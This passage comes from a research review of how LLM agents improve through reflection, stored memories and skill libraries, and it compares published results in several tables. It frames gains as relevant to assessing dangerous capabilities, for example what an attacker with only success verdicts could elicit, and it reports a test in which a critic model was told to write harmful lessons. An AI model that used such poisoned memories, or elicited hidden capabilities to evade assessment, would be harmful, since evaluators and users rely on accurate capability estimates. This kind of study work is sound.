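which is higher than a only if f / b > a / (1 − a). For a model with 95.5% accuracy, the right-hand side is about 21. It would have to be 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. An answer key makes b zero, so the score cannot fall. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result, that reflection raises accuracy as long as the errors in checking stay within certain bounds. The checker doesn't have to be strong, but it must not reject too many correct steps.

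*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the value of unaided review depends on the task, for instance on whether a model can check its answer against explicit constraints. But the measured gain can be misleading if the first prompt leaves those constraints out. In an earlier study, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and self-correction raised the share of words it used from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly ask for all the words. When they added that instruction, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of them on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

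### Spending the same budget on fresh attempts

Programming problems often come with good tests, so an agent can get reliable feedback. Even then, writing a critique and a repaired program uses computation that could have gone into writing new programs. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared these two uses. In self-repair, the model writes several programs and runs them on the full test suite. For each program that fails, it receives the error message, explains the problem and writes a repaired version. In the baseline, the model independently writes as many programs as self-repair produces in total, including repairs, and runs them on the same tests.

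On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, whether self-repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it split its budget between initial programs and repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 5% more problems than 20 independent programs, but two initial programs with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 independent ones. The best split Olausson and colleagues tried solved 8% more problems than independent programs did. They think varied initial programs matter most because one of them is then more likely to be close to correct. Measuring the budget in programs also makes self-repair look slightly better than it is, since it ignores the tokens the model spends on explanations.

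In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) then re-ran Reflexion on HumanEval against baselines that most papers on coding agents had left out. Their "retry" baseline has GPT-4 write up to five programs, stopping once one passes the example tests in the problem description. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature setting, which makes the model's output more varied. They ran each agent five times with a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and repeated the comparison with one from June 2023 in case the newer model had seen the problems in training. Costs are for all 164 problems.

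| Agent | Accuracy, April 2024 model | Cost | Accuracy, June 2023 model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one program | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |

Reflexion's 11-point advantage was gone. With the April 2024 model, it solved about three fewer problems than a single program from GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance. With the June 2023 model, it scored six points lower. It also cost more than either retry strategy.

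The comparison isn't quite even, because Reflexion had at most two rounds and used tests it had written itself, while the retry agents had up to five attempts and the supplied examples. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the written reflection, but it does show that an assessor could get better results from the same model with a cheaper method than Reflexion. If the assessor's best scaffold already included retries, adopting Reflexion would have lowered the score from the assessed level by 4 points with the newer model and 9 with the older one.

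### When a reflection is worth its cost

Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks, but there are good reasons to think it sometimes does. HumanEval problems are short and GPT-4 could already solve most of them, so retrying cost little and was likely to work. On a long task, an attempt may cost far more than writing a paragraph about what went wrong.

Suppose a fresh attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. Writing a reflection costs an extra r and raises the probability to q. If these numbers stay the same from one attempt to the next, the expected cost of reaching a success is c / p without reflection and (c + r) / q with it. Reflection is cheaper if

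q / p > 1 + r / c

When the task is to write a short function, a reflection may cost as much as the attempt, so it would have to double the chance of success to justify its cost. If an attempt costs $2 and a reflection costs 2 cents (invented figures), a relative improvement of just over 1% in that chance is enough.

Whether q is higher than p depends largely on the quality of the critique. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 failed programs written by GPT-4, and collected two explanations per program. GPT-4 tried to repair the programs using either these explanations or its own. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the human explanations raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared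 with 7 of 80 for the human ones. The human explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, but GPT-4's never did.

Better critiques from another model also helped. GPT-3.5 solved more APPS problems with explanations from GPT-4 than with its own explanations or by sampling new programs. With its own explanations, its best setting beat the baseline by 34% in relative terms on the hardest problems, but only marginally across all problems. An agent that receives detailed error messages or comments from a competent reviewer may therefore benefit much more from reflection than one that is told only that it failed.

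### Reasoning models and newer agents

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and these models often review their work without a scaffold prompting them to. *ReflCtrl* (2025) found that this review takes up 23% to 36% of the reasoning tokens. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the review mostly confirmed the first candidate answer. Improvements in accuracy came mainly from getting that first answer right.

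Adding another round of review seems to help little. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra self-correction brought DeepSeek-V3 only minimal gains and used more computation, and suggests this is because the model had already learned to correct itself in training. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, both with and without reasoning training.

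*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) compared written reflection with a plain retry on a more open-ended task. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write trick questions for a psychology test without copying existing ones. Each question needed an intuitive wrong answer and a single correct one. Three language models judged the questions. If a question failed, the model that wrote it explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

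The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over three forms of written advice and the plain retry. Only failed questions got another attempt, so the share could not fall. If each new question had a 23% chance of being valid, one extra attempt alone would bring the total to 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 41%. The advice did little to prevent repeated mistakes. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 84% to 85% of cases with written advice and in 89% with a plain retry. Reasoning models gained no more than the others.

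These tasks don't require a long series of actions, and Reflexion had done best on tasks that do. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used Reflexion as a baseline on three benchmarks that require long series of actions: text adventures from the Jericho collection, simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, and Crafter, a survival game. Every method used the same frozen model, Gemma-4-31B, and had the same number of episodes and steps. The score was the average over the last four episodes.

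Sun and colleagues found that Reflexion did worse than an agent that kept as many full transcripts of past episodes as would fit in its context. Reflexion scored lower in 31 of 33 combinations of task and budget, tied in one and scored higher in one. In the adventure game *Detective*, it averaged 17.5 points after 70 episodes, compared with 252.5 for the agent with transcripts. By contrast, Shinn and colleagues had found that reflection added eight points on HotpotQA over showing the agent its most recent trajectory. One likely reason for the difference is that newer models can read many transcripts at once, and a transcript preserves the exact actions that worked, which a short reflection may leave out. Sun and colleagues did not test an agent without memory, so their results can't show whether Reflexion was better than starting afresh each time.

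Their own method, EARN, stores numbers and action sequences instead of critiques. After each episode it gives credit to the actions that led up to a rise in the score, with less credit if earlier episodes had already reached that score repeatedly. The frozen model then proposes several actions with a confidence p⁰ for each, and EARN adjusts these to

p(a | s) ∝ p⁰(a | s) · exp(β · Â(s, a))

where Â is the standardised credit for action a in situation s and β sets how strongly credit counts. In the last four episodes, EARN replays the best stored sequence of actions for as long as the situation matches its records.

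EARN had the best score, or tied for it, in 31 of the 33 combinations. The comparison somewhat favours EARN, because it switches to replay in exactly the four episodes that count. When Sun and colleagues switched replay off in two of the adventure games, *ZTUU* and *Zork III*, EARN's averages fell from 20.8 to 12.0 and from 4.0 to 3.0, still well above Reflexion's 0.0 and 0.8. The games report every change in the score, so EARN can learn which actions raised it without explaining why.

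Many tasks give agents only a success or failure signal, and even that can be unreliable. In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents that see each task only once and must apply what they learn to different tasks. The method kept a growing playbook of advice in the agent's prompt. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, agents with the playbook did no better overall than agents that did not adapt.

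To find out what the agents could have learned from their failures, Hu built an automated audit and applied it to 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74, and good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. In the other 39, an agent would have had little basis for blaming its own actions when it reflected. Because Hu chose tasks with frequent failures, the audit does not show how common such problems are in Toolathlon as a whole, but it does cover the kind of tasks that prompt an agent to reflect.

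### What remains after the task

Reflexion keeps separate reflections for each task, and most of them concern that task's particular objects, documents or lines of code. A note that the lamp is on desk 1, for example, is useless in any other room. Once the evaluator accepts an attempt, the agent begins the next task with an empty memory and the same weights and scaffold.

This makes reflection fairly easy to allow for in a capability test. The assessor can run the whole loop, with as many attempts and as much feedback as a user would have, and nothing builds up later that the test would miss. If the agent keeps its reflections for other tasks, however, they can keep accumulating after the test.

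## Stored trajectories and lessons drawn from them

A note for a single task can record a specific detail, such as which desk has the lamp. Notes meant for other tasks are harder to write because those tasks aren't known yet. The agent also has to find the right note later among hundreds of others. Designers of such a memory have to decide how much of each attempt to keep, whether to include failures, how the agent searches the memory, and who judges whether an attempt succeeded.

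### Insights, workflows and strategies

*ExpeL* (2023) describes an agent that practises on a set of training tasks, draws written insights from them, and uses those insights on separate evaluation tasks. The agent did better than the basic ReAct scaffold, and insights from one group of tasks could also help with another. All the insights fitted into the model's context, but the paper predicts that an agent that keeps learning indefinitely would have to search them instead.

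In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a model reads completed web tasks and extracts workflows, which are written routines for recurring jobs. For the shop's refund agent, a workflow might be to open the order, read the payment record and refund each part to the card it came from. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that the store grows with the variety of workflows rather than the number of attempts, which keeps it small. According to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), the method cannot learn from failures, recoveries from errors or runs that succeeded inefficiently.

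*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies from both successes and failures. After each task, the model reads its own trajectory and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer. It then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. It is told to write lessons that aren't tied to one website or query. The scaffold adds these lessons to a store and never deletes anything from it. When a new task arrives, the scaffold turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the past request with the closest embedding and adds the lessons from that attempt to the prompt.

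Ouyang and colleagues compared three forms of memory on 684 WebArena tasks, using the same search method for each. The agent attempted each task in turn before storing anything from it. Synapse, an earlier method, stores past trajectories as examples.

| Model | No memory | Trajectories (Synapse) | Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | Strategies (ReasoningBank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
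| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

All three models did best with strategies, and Claude did slightly worse with workflows than with no memory. On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Extra attempts don't seem to explain the WebArena gain. On the shopping site, Ouyang and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash make five attempts at each task without memory and choose the best one itself. It solved 42.2% of the tasks this way, compared with 49.7% in a single attempt with ReasoningBank. But the gain has not held up well in other studies. Hajimiri and colleagues found that ReasoningBank scored lower than an agent without memory when the two had comparable budgets, and Song and colleagues found almost no gain from ReasoningBank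 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence that these strategies carry over to unfamiliar work is also weak. Ouyang and colleagues cite WebArena's multi-site tasks, where ReasoningBank beat the best competing result by an average of 4.6 points. But there are only 29 such tasks, so the lead amounts to four more successes across all three models combined.

Full transcripts, by contrast, beat short reflections in tests by Sun and colleagues, where agents played the same games repeatedly. WebArena's tasks vary more, so a transcript of one may contain little that applies to the next. The best form of memory probably depends on how often tasks repeat.

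### Failures, and the judge that spots them

A failed attempt can be a useful warning but is a bad example to copy. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to ReasoningBank's store, the success rate on the shopping site rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. Adding them to Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts routines to follow, lowered the rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, found much the same on a different kind of task. Their agents searched Wikipedia to answer a mix of ordinary questions and ones with no answer, for example because the person or place doesn't exist. The overall score gave 70% of the weight to correct answers and 30% to refusing or asking for clarification when a question had no answer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, agents scored 47.8 using condensed trajectories from successes and 43.8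 using those from failures. One-sentence principles worked better when they came from failures (46.9) than from successes (43.5).

An agent needs a judge to sort its successes from its failures. ReasoningBank uses the model itself as the judge, and on the shopping site it was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the true labels, and success rates stayed about the same between 70% and 90% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, and it may be, but success rates would also stay flat if the content of the lessons hardly mattered. Zhao and colleagues replaced ReasoningBank's lessons with meaningless symbols and found that the content did hardly matter.

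### One long playbook

An agent can avoid the search problem by reading its whole memory every time. In an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites the entire memory after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this failed on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and file storage. After 60 tasks, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory.

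ACE stores memory as a playbook of separate entries, each with an ID and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. One call to the model attempts the task, a second criticises the attempt, and a third proposes new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

Zhang and colleagues built a playbook from AppWorld's training tasks, going over them up to five times, and tested it on separate tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average of four completion rates rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. Filling the context with worked training examples instead gave 46.0%. The gains were smaller with gpt-oss-120b (34.6% to 40.5%) and GPT-5.1 (54.2% to 60.2%). They tested GPT-5.1 only on the easier of the two test sets.

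This is some of the better evidence for learning that carries over to new tasks, but the playbook more than doubled the input tokens per test task, from about 172,000 to 366,000. Most of the extra text is the same each time, so providers can cache it and charge much less for it. The comparison still doesn't show how well the plain agent would do with a similar budget.

ACE also depends on feedback. On AppWorld it hardly needed the official answers, reaching 57.2% without them, because the agent can learn a good deal from code that crashes. FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial documents, provides no such feedback. ACE raised accuracy there from 70.7% to 78.3% when it could learn from the correct labels of the training set. When it had to learn during the test without any labels, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

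Zhang and colleagues told the critic model, which reviews attempts, to write harmful lessons on purpose. Accuracy on FiNER dropped to 66.7% when the critic did so at every step, but was still 76.1% when it did so only at every fifth step.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections at a bank

Tablan and colleagues tested what an agent can learn from the feedback a business already has. They used the banking part of τ-bench, where GPT-5.2 plays a customer with a hidden goal and the agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state. The agent attempts each of the 97 tasks four times. Even without memory, the agent can search the bank's policy documents.

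In the "verdict" condition, the agent learns after each conversation only whether it succeeded. In the "correction" condition, it also receives the right sequence of actions after a failure. In both conditions, it writes a rule of the form "when the customer does this, then do that". After a correction, the agent must copy the tool names and important values into the rule word for word, and the scaffold rejects the rule if any are missing.

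Tablan and colleagues also froze the memory that each model had built from corrections and let the other model read it but not add to it.

| Model and memory | Success per trial | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
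| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's memory | 28.9% | 51 of 97 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's memory | 31.4% | 46 of 97 | 78% |

Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with verdicts as without memory, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2). With corrections, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory, a gain of 10.6 points (5.7 to 15.7). Sonnet gained 14.9 points from corrections (8.8 to 21.1). Each success rate is an average over all four trials.

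The averages understate how well the agents did once they had learned something, because they include the first trial. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first trial and 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48.

The hold rate is the chance that an agent solves a task again in the trial after it succeeded. It sounds like a measure of memory, but an agent that remembers nothing has a hold rate too, because it keeps succeeding on the same easy tasks. If it solves task i with probability p_i in every trial, its expected hold rate is

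Σ p_i² / Σ p_i

An agent can have a high hold rate without memory if some tasks are much easier for it than others. For example, an agent that always solves one task and solves ten others 10% of the time succeeds in 18% of its trials, but its hold rate is 1.1 / 2 = 55%. Mistral Large's 65% with corrections is therefore weak evidence of retention, since its rate without memory was 61%. Its rate with verdicts was higher, at 88%, but the rate without memory is based on so few successes that the interval around it runs from 25% to 83%. The clearest evidence of retention comes from Sonnet, which held 83% of its successes with corrections and 70% without memory, a difference of 12.6 points (1.3 to 26.1).

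Both models benefited from using the other's memory. Mistral Large gained 22.4 points from Sonnet's memory, and Sonnet gained 6.6 from that of Mistral Large, a much weaker model. Mistral Large also did better with Sonnet's memory than with its own, partly because it had a finished memory from the first trial on. But its 28.9% with Sonnet's memory is still above the 23.7% it reached with its own in the fourth trial. Other pairs of models may not benefit. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, a study in which one model scored lower with another's memory than with none, because the notes included habits that suited only the model that wrote them.

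### What the banking result measures

The agent attempts the same 97 tasks four times, and each correction contains the right actions for that task. This raises the objection that the memory just stores answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before it can apply a rule. They also argue that rules that help another model must contain general knowledge of the task.

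The first reply is partly convincing. After a failure, the verified actions should be in the store, but Mistral Large still solved only 23 of 97 tasks in the last trial, so finding the right rule and carrying it out is evidently still hard. The second reply is weaker, because an answer key would also help any agent that read it.

Whether lessons carry over between tasks can be tested better with their own data. They ran the first trial of all 97 tasks before starting any second trial, so on the later tasks in that round the agent could use lessons from most of the others. If those lessons helped, the first round should have gone noticeably better with memory. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections, 5 with verdicts and 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26 with corrections and 22 without. These differences are well within what chance could produce. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge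 that lessons barely affected other tasks, and they suspect that each task in this benchmark depends on its own decisive rule.

So the experiment measures how well an agent retains and reuses what it was told about recurring tasks. That is very useful to a bank whose customers keep making the same requests, but it provides no evidence that the agent improves on new kinds of task. A replication would also be useful, because each condition ran only once and all three researchers work for The Memory Company, whose product Spark supplied the memory. They have released their code and data, which should make the experiment easier to replicate.

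When assessing a model's dangerous abilities, the correction results matter less than their size suggests, because anyone who can supply the verified steps already knows how to do the task. Verdicts are closer to what an attacker would have, since it is often obvious whether an attack worked. Verdicts added about 4 points over the benchmark's standard agent, but they were not tested with the best scaffold an assessor could find.

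*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain with a similar limitation. Before the test, the agents practise in the software they will be tested on, check the results and write down what they learn. The memory is then frozen. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 82 computer tasks, the average partial score rose from 72.0% to 79.0%, and the number of fully completed tasks from 31 to 35. But the agent that sets the practice exercises sees the test request, so the memory is tailored to the test. For tasks where the practice didn't finish, Zhu and colleagues used the score achieved without memory.

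The scaffold seems to have contributed more than the memory did. Kimi-K3, one of the system's two models, has a published score of 58.3% on this benchmark, nearly 14 points below what the new scaffold achieved with an empty memory. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the other model, GLM-5.3, carries out the tasks. An assessor who had already found a scaffold that good would see a gain of at most the remaining 7 points.

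### Where memory helped little or hurt

Tan and colleagues had ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and two other methods each build a memory from 200 training questions, then tested each method on 400 separate questions. Averaged over the four methods and two datasets, memory raised the overall score by 1.9 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and lowered it by 0.9 with Qwen3-235B. Memory mostly made the agents more cautious. DeepSeek's share of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions rose by 11.3 points, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 2.1.

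On KUQ, one of the two datasets, a fixed hint written by a person raised the score more than any of the four memory methods. With DeepSeek, the hint raised the overall score from 41.6 to 49.5, while the best memory method reached 47.9. On the other dataset, UAQFact, the same hint made the agent refuse too often and lowered its score. An assessor who tried a few such hints would have gotten much of the gain on KUQ without a memory method.

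The lessons also transferred poorly between datasets. Tan and colleagues tested two models with four methods each, and in seven of the eight cases, memories from KUQ lowered the score on UAQFact. Memories transferred better between the two models. In six of eight cases on KUQ, an agent scored higher with the other model's memories than with none.

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory methods on five reasoning and programming benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent without memory averaged 48.2%, and two of the methods scored lower by less than 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, every method beat the agent without memory. Results varied more on individual benchmarks, and two methods lowered DeepSeek's score on programming problems from 31.1% to 28.4%. Most of the methods made little difference on average, and only BEAM, the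 paper's new method, gained more than four points with both models.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached 15 memory methods to DeepSeek-V3.2 in *EvoMemBench* and found some much larger effects, both positive and negative. On four sets of 50 tool-use tasks, the agent averaged 45.0% success without memory, 54.5% with Agent Workflow Memory and 68.5% with ReasoningBank. Keyword search over past episodes reached 63.5%, so most of ReasoningBank's gain didn't require a model to write lessons. ACE averaged 43.0%, slightly worse than no memory. It raised success on vehicle control from 36% to 56% but cut it on trading from 54% to 14%. In a simulated household, ACE improved success on most chores but reduced it on cooling objects from 61% to 21%.

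Wang and colleagues tested agents on questions that require knowledge from a shared background text, and concluded that memory helps with hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. On the easiest third of the questions, the best memory method scored 50.0%, compared with 52.1% without memory. On the hardest third, the memory method ACE scored 13.0%, compared with 0.0% without memory.

Much of this pattern may come from how the questions were split into thirds. They were sorted by the score of the agent without memory, apparently in the same run that serves as the baseline. Questions it got right by luck therefore fell in the easy third, and those it missed by bad luck fell in the hard third, where its score couldn't go any lower. Averaging the three thirds removes most of this effect, and ACE's lead shrinks to about 3 points (24.8% against 21.6%), while ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory show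 no gain. ACE's 13.0% on the hard third also depends on very few answers. It is the average of four categories, one of which seems to have only nine hard questions, and three correct answers there supplied 8.3 of the 13 points.

### Memories that are similar but wrong

Negative transfer occurs when experience from one task makes an agent worse at another. With stored lessons, it usually starts when the scaffold retrieves memories that resemble the new request, because requests that sound alike can need different actions. Xu and colleagues give the example of a lesson that recommends exploring a data structure recursively, which works well on small inputs but can exhaust the computer's memory on large ones. Hippo's lesson from the search for starred repositories misled its agent in the same way.

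A simple model shows why this matters more for agents that are already good. Suppose an agent solves a share a of its tasks without memory. With memory, it follows whatever lesson it finds, succeeds if the lesson fits and fails if it doesn't. If lessons fit in a share q of cases, its new success rate is q, so memory helps only if

q > a

If an agent always follows its stored lessons and they fit 60% of the time, it succeeds on 60% of its tasks. That is a gain of 50 points for an agent that used to succeed on 10%, and a loss of 20 points for one that succeeded on 80%. Real agents ignore some bad advice, so the actual effects are smaller. But based on this calculation, the hard-versus-easy pattern in EvoMemBench could be partly real.

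In the banking experiment, Sonnet solved 40 tasks at least once without memory, but it never solved 6 of them with corrections. It had probably solved some of those 6 by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for one task, which Sonnet solved in three of four trials without memory, in none with its own corrections, and in all four with Mistral's memory. To limit mix-ups between similar situations, Tablan and colleagues have the agent merge the rules for them into one rule with two branches, each of which depends on something the customer visibly says or does.

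BEAM estimates how useful a memory will be for the task at hand. A small, separately trained model reads the task and the memory and outputs a Beta distribution, which describes both the probability that the memory will help and how uncertain that estimate is. For example, if all probabilities start out equally likely, a memory that helped in its only use would get an estimate of 67% with a standard deviation of 24 points, while one that helped in 97 of 100 uses would get 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A plain success rate would rank the first memory higher, at 100% compared with 97%.

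The scaffold then draws a random value from each distribution and uses the memories with the highest values, so uncertain ones are sometimes used. To find out which memories helped, it repeats the task with a different one left out each time and compares the results. Xu and colleagues found that choosing memories by similarity alone lowered scores on all three benchmarks they checked. But the repeated runs take a lot of computation, and an agent can't undo a real refund to try the task again without one of its memories.

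### Gains by study

The table gives scores in percent, or in points for the question-answering study. "In sequence" means that the agent attempted each task before storing anything from it, although earlier tasks may have been close variants of it. None of these comparisons matched total computation, including the computation used to build the memory.

| Study and method | Test and model | Without → with memory | Test tasks held out? | Compute matched? |
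|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 → 48.8 | In sequence | Step limit only |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 → 40.8 | In sequence | Step limit only |
| Zhang and colleagues, ACE | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 → 59.4 | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, ACE without labels | FiNER, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 → 67.3 | In sequence | No |
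| Tablan and colleagues, verdicts | τ-bench banking, Mistral Large | 6.4 → 10.3 | No | No |
| Tablan and colleagues, corrections | τ-bench banking, Mistral Large | 6.4 → 17.0 | No | No |
| Tablan and colleagues, corrections | τ-bench banking, Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 → 39.7 | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, RSIAgent | OSWorld 2.0, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 | 72.0 → 79.0 | No | No |
| Tan and colleagues, average of four methods | Two question sets, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.1 → 55.0 | Yes | Step limit only |
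| Tan and colleagues, average of four methods | Two question sets, Qwen3-235B | 52.4 → 51.5 | Yes | Step limit only |
| Xu and colleagues, BEAM | Five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.2 → 53.4 | In sequence | No |
| Wang and colleagues, ReasoningBank | Tool use, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0 → 68.5 | In sequence | No |
| Wang and colleagues, ACE | Tool use, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0 → 43.0 | In sequence | No |

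## Libraries of reusable skills

An agent using a written lesson has to work out the steps each time, while a skill supplies them. A good skill therefore saves more work than a lesson, but the agent may run a bad one without checking it, which can do more damage. People also write many skills, and these can raise an agent's score without the agent learning anything from its own attempts.

### Voyager

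The idea became popular with *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that used GPT-4 to explore, mine and build in the game Minecraft. Its only goal was to discover as many different things as possible. In a step called the automatic curriculum, GPT-4 proposed a task that suited the agent's situation, such as smelting iron once it had ore and a furnace. GPT-4 then wrote a JavaScript function for the task, and the scaffold ran it in the game. If the code crashed or the agent lacked materials, the scaffold sent the error to GPT-4, which revised the function. In a step called self-verification, a separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the agent had completed the task. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

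When a function passed the check, the scaffold stored it with a short description. For each new task, the scaffold searched these descriptions and gave GPT-4 the five closest functions. New functions could call old ones, so a function for making an iron pickaxe could reuse the one for smelting iron.

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, was compared with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which Voyager's team had adapted to the game. In 160 rounds of writing code, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best competitor. It also travelled 2.3 times as far and made its first wooden tools 15.3 times as fast. Most of this lead came from parts of the agent other than the skill library. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing self-verification reduced it by 73%. Without the library, the agent did well at first but made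 little progress in the later stages.

Voyager also attempted four new tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe, three times each in a new world, starting with an empty inventory. With its library, it succeeded in all 12 runs and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 and needed 26 to 36 rounds. The library reduced the number of rounds by about a third but barely changed the success rate.

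The game interface made Voyager's job much easier. The agent received the state of the game as text, and its code could call ready-made functions for mining a block or crafting an item, actions that take a human player many separate movements. GPT-4 also knew a lot about Minecraft from its training data. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead, the agent found less than a fifth as many items. GPT-4 could probably have written many of Voyager's skills again with a few more tries, which would explain why the library mainly saved time.

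### Skills as folders

Most coding agents now support skill folders in a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each folder contains a file of instructions, with a name and a one-line description at the top, and may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent at first sees only the names and descriptions, and opens a folder when its description seems to fit the task. The shop's refund agent might see "split refunds: use when a customer paid in more than one way", open the folder and run the script inside.

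Loading skills on demand keeps the context short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found that a typical instruction file has about 1,200 tokens. A library of 200 such skills would take up 240,000 tokens if the agent loaded them all, but only 10,000 if it loaded just a 50-token description of each. The drawback is that the agent has to choose skills from one-line descriptions.

Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections in 2026. By their own scoring, the average quality was 6.2 out of 12. A skill can also stop working when the software it was written for changes.

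### Rewriting skills after failures

The system in *Memento-Skills* starts with five basic skills, such as web search, and writes the rest itself. For each question, a search model picks a skill, or the language model writes a new one if nothing fits. A judge then compares the agent's answer with the reference answer. If the answer is wrong, the model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill contributed most to the error and edits that skill's instructions or code. If a skill has failed too often, the model replaces it or adds a new one instead. The scaffold tests each edited skill on a generated case and undoes the edit if the skill fails. The agent can then retry the question.

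The success rate on the training questions rose from 65.1% to 91.6% for GAIA and from 30.8% to 54.5% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. These gains are weak evidence of learning because the agent was retrying the same questions after a judge had seen the answers. The main results come from separate test questions, 65 for GAIA and 342 for Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 100 and 788 for training. The training and test questions from Humanity's Last Exam cover the same eight subjects.

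On the GAIA test questions, the full system scored 66.0% and a version that never edited or added skills scored 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were 38.7% and 17.9%, a difference of about 71 questions, which is far too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of this came from the finished library. On its first pass through the training questions, the full system already scored about 13 points higher on both benchmarks than the restricted version did on the test. By the final test, the full system had gained only 1 more point on GAIA and 8 on Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison is rough, since the training questions may have been easier and the library was already growing during the first pass. But most of the skills the system improved on GAIA were never used in the test, because the test questions were too different. On Humanity's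 Last Exam, the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another. The evidence that learning carries over to new questions is therefore fairly good for Humanity's Last Exam and weak for GAIA.

The experiment also didn't test a plain agent with the same model, so it can't show how much the system improved on what an assessor could get from a good scaffold without a library.

### Skills written by people

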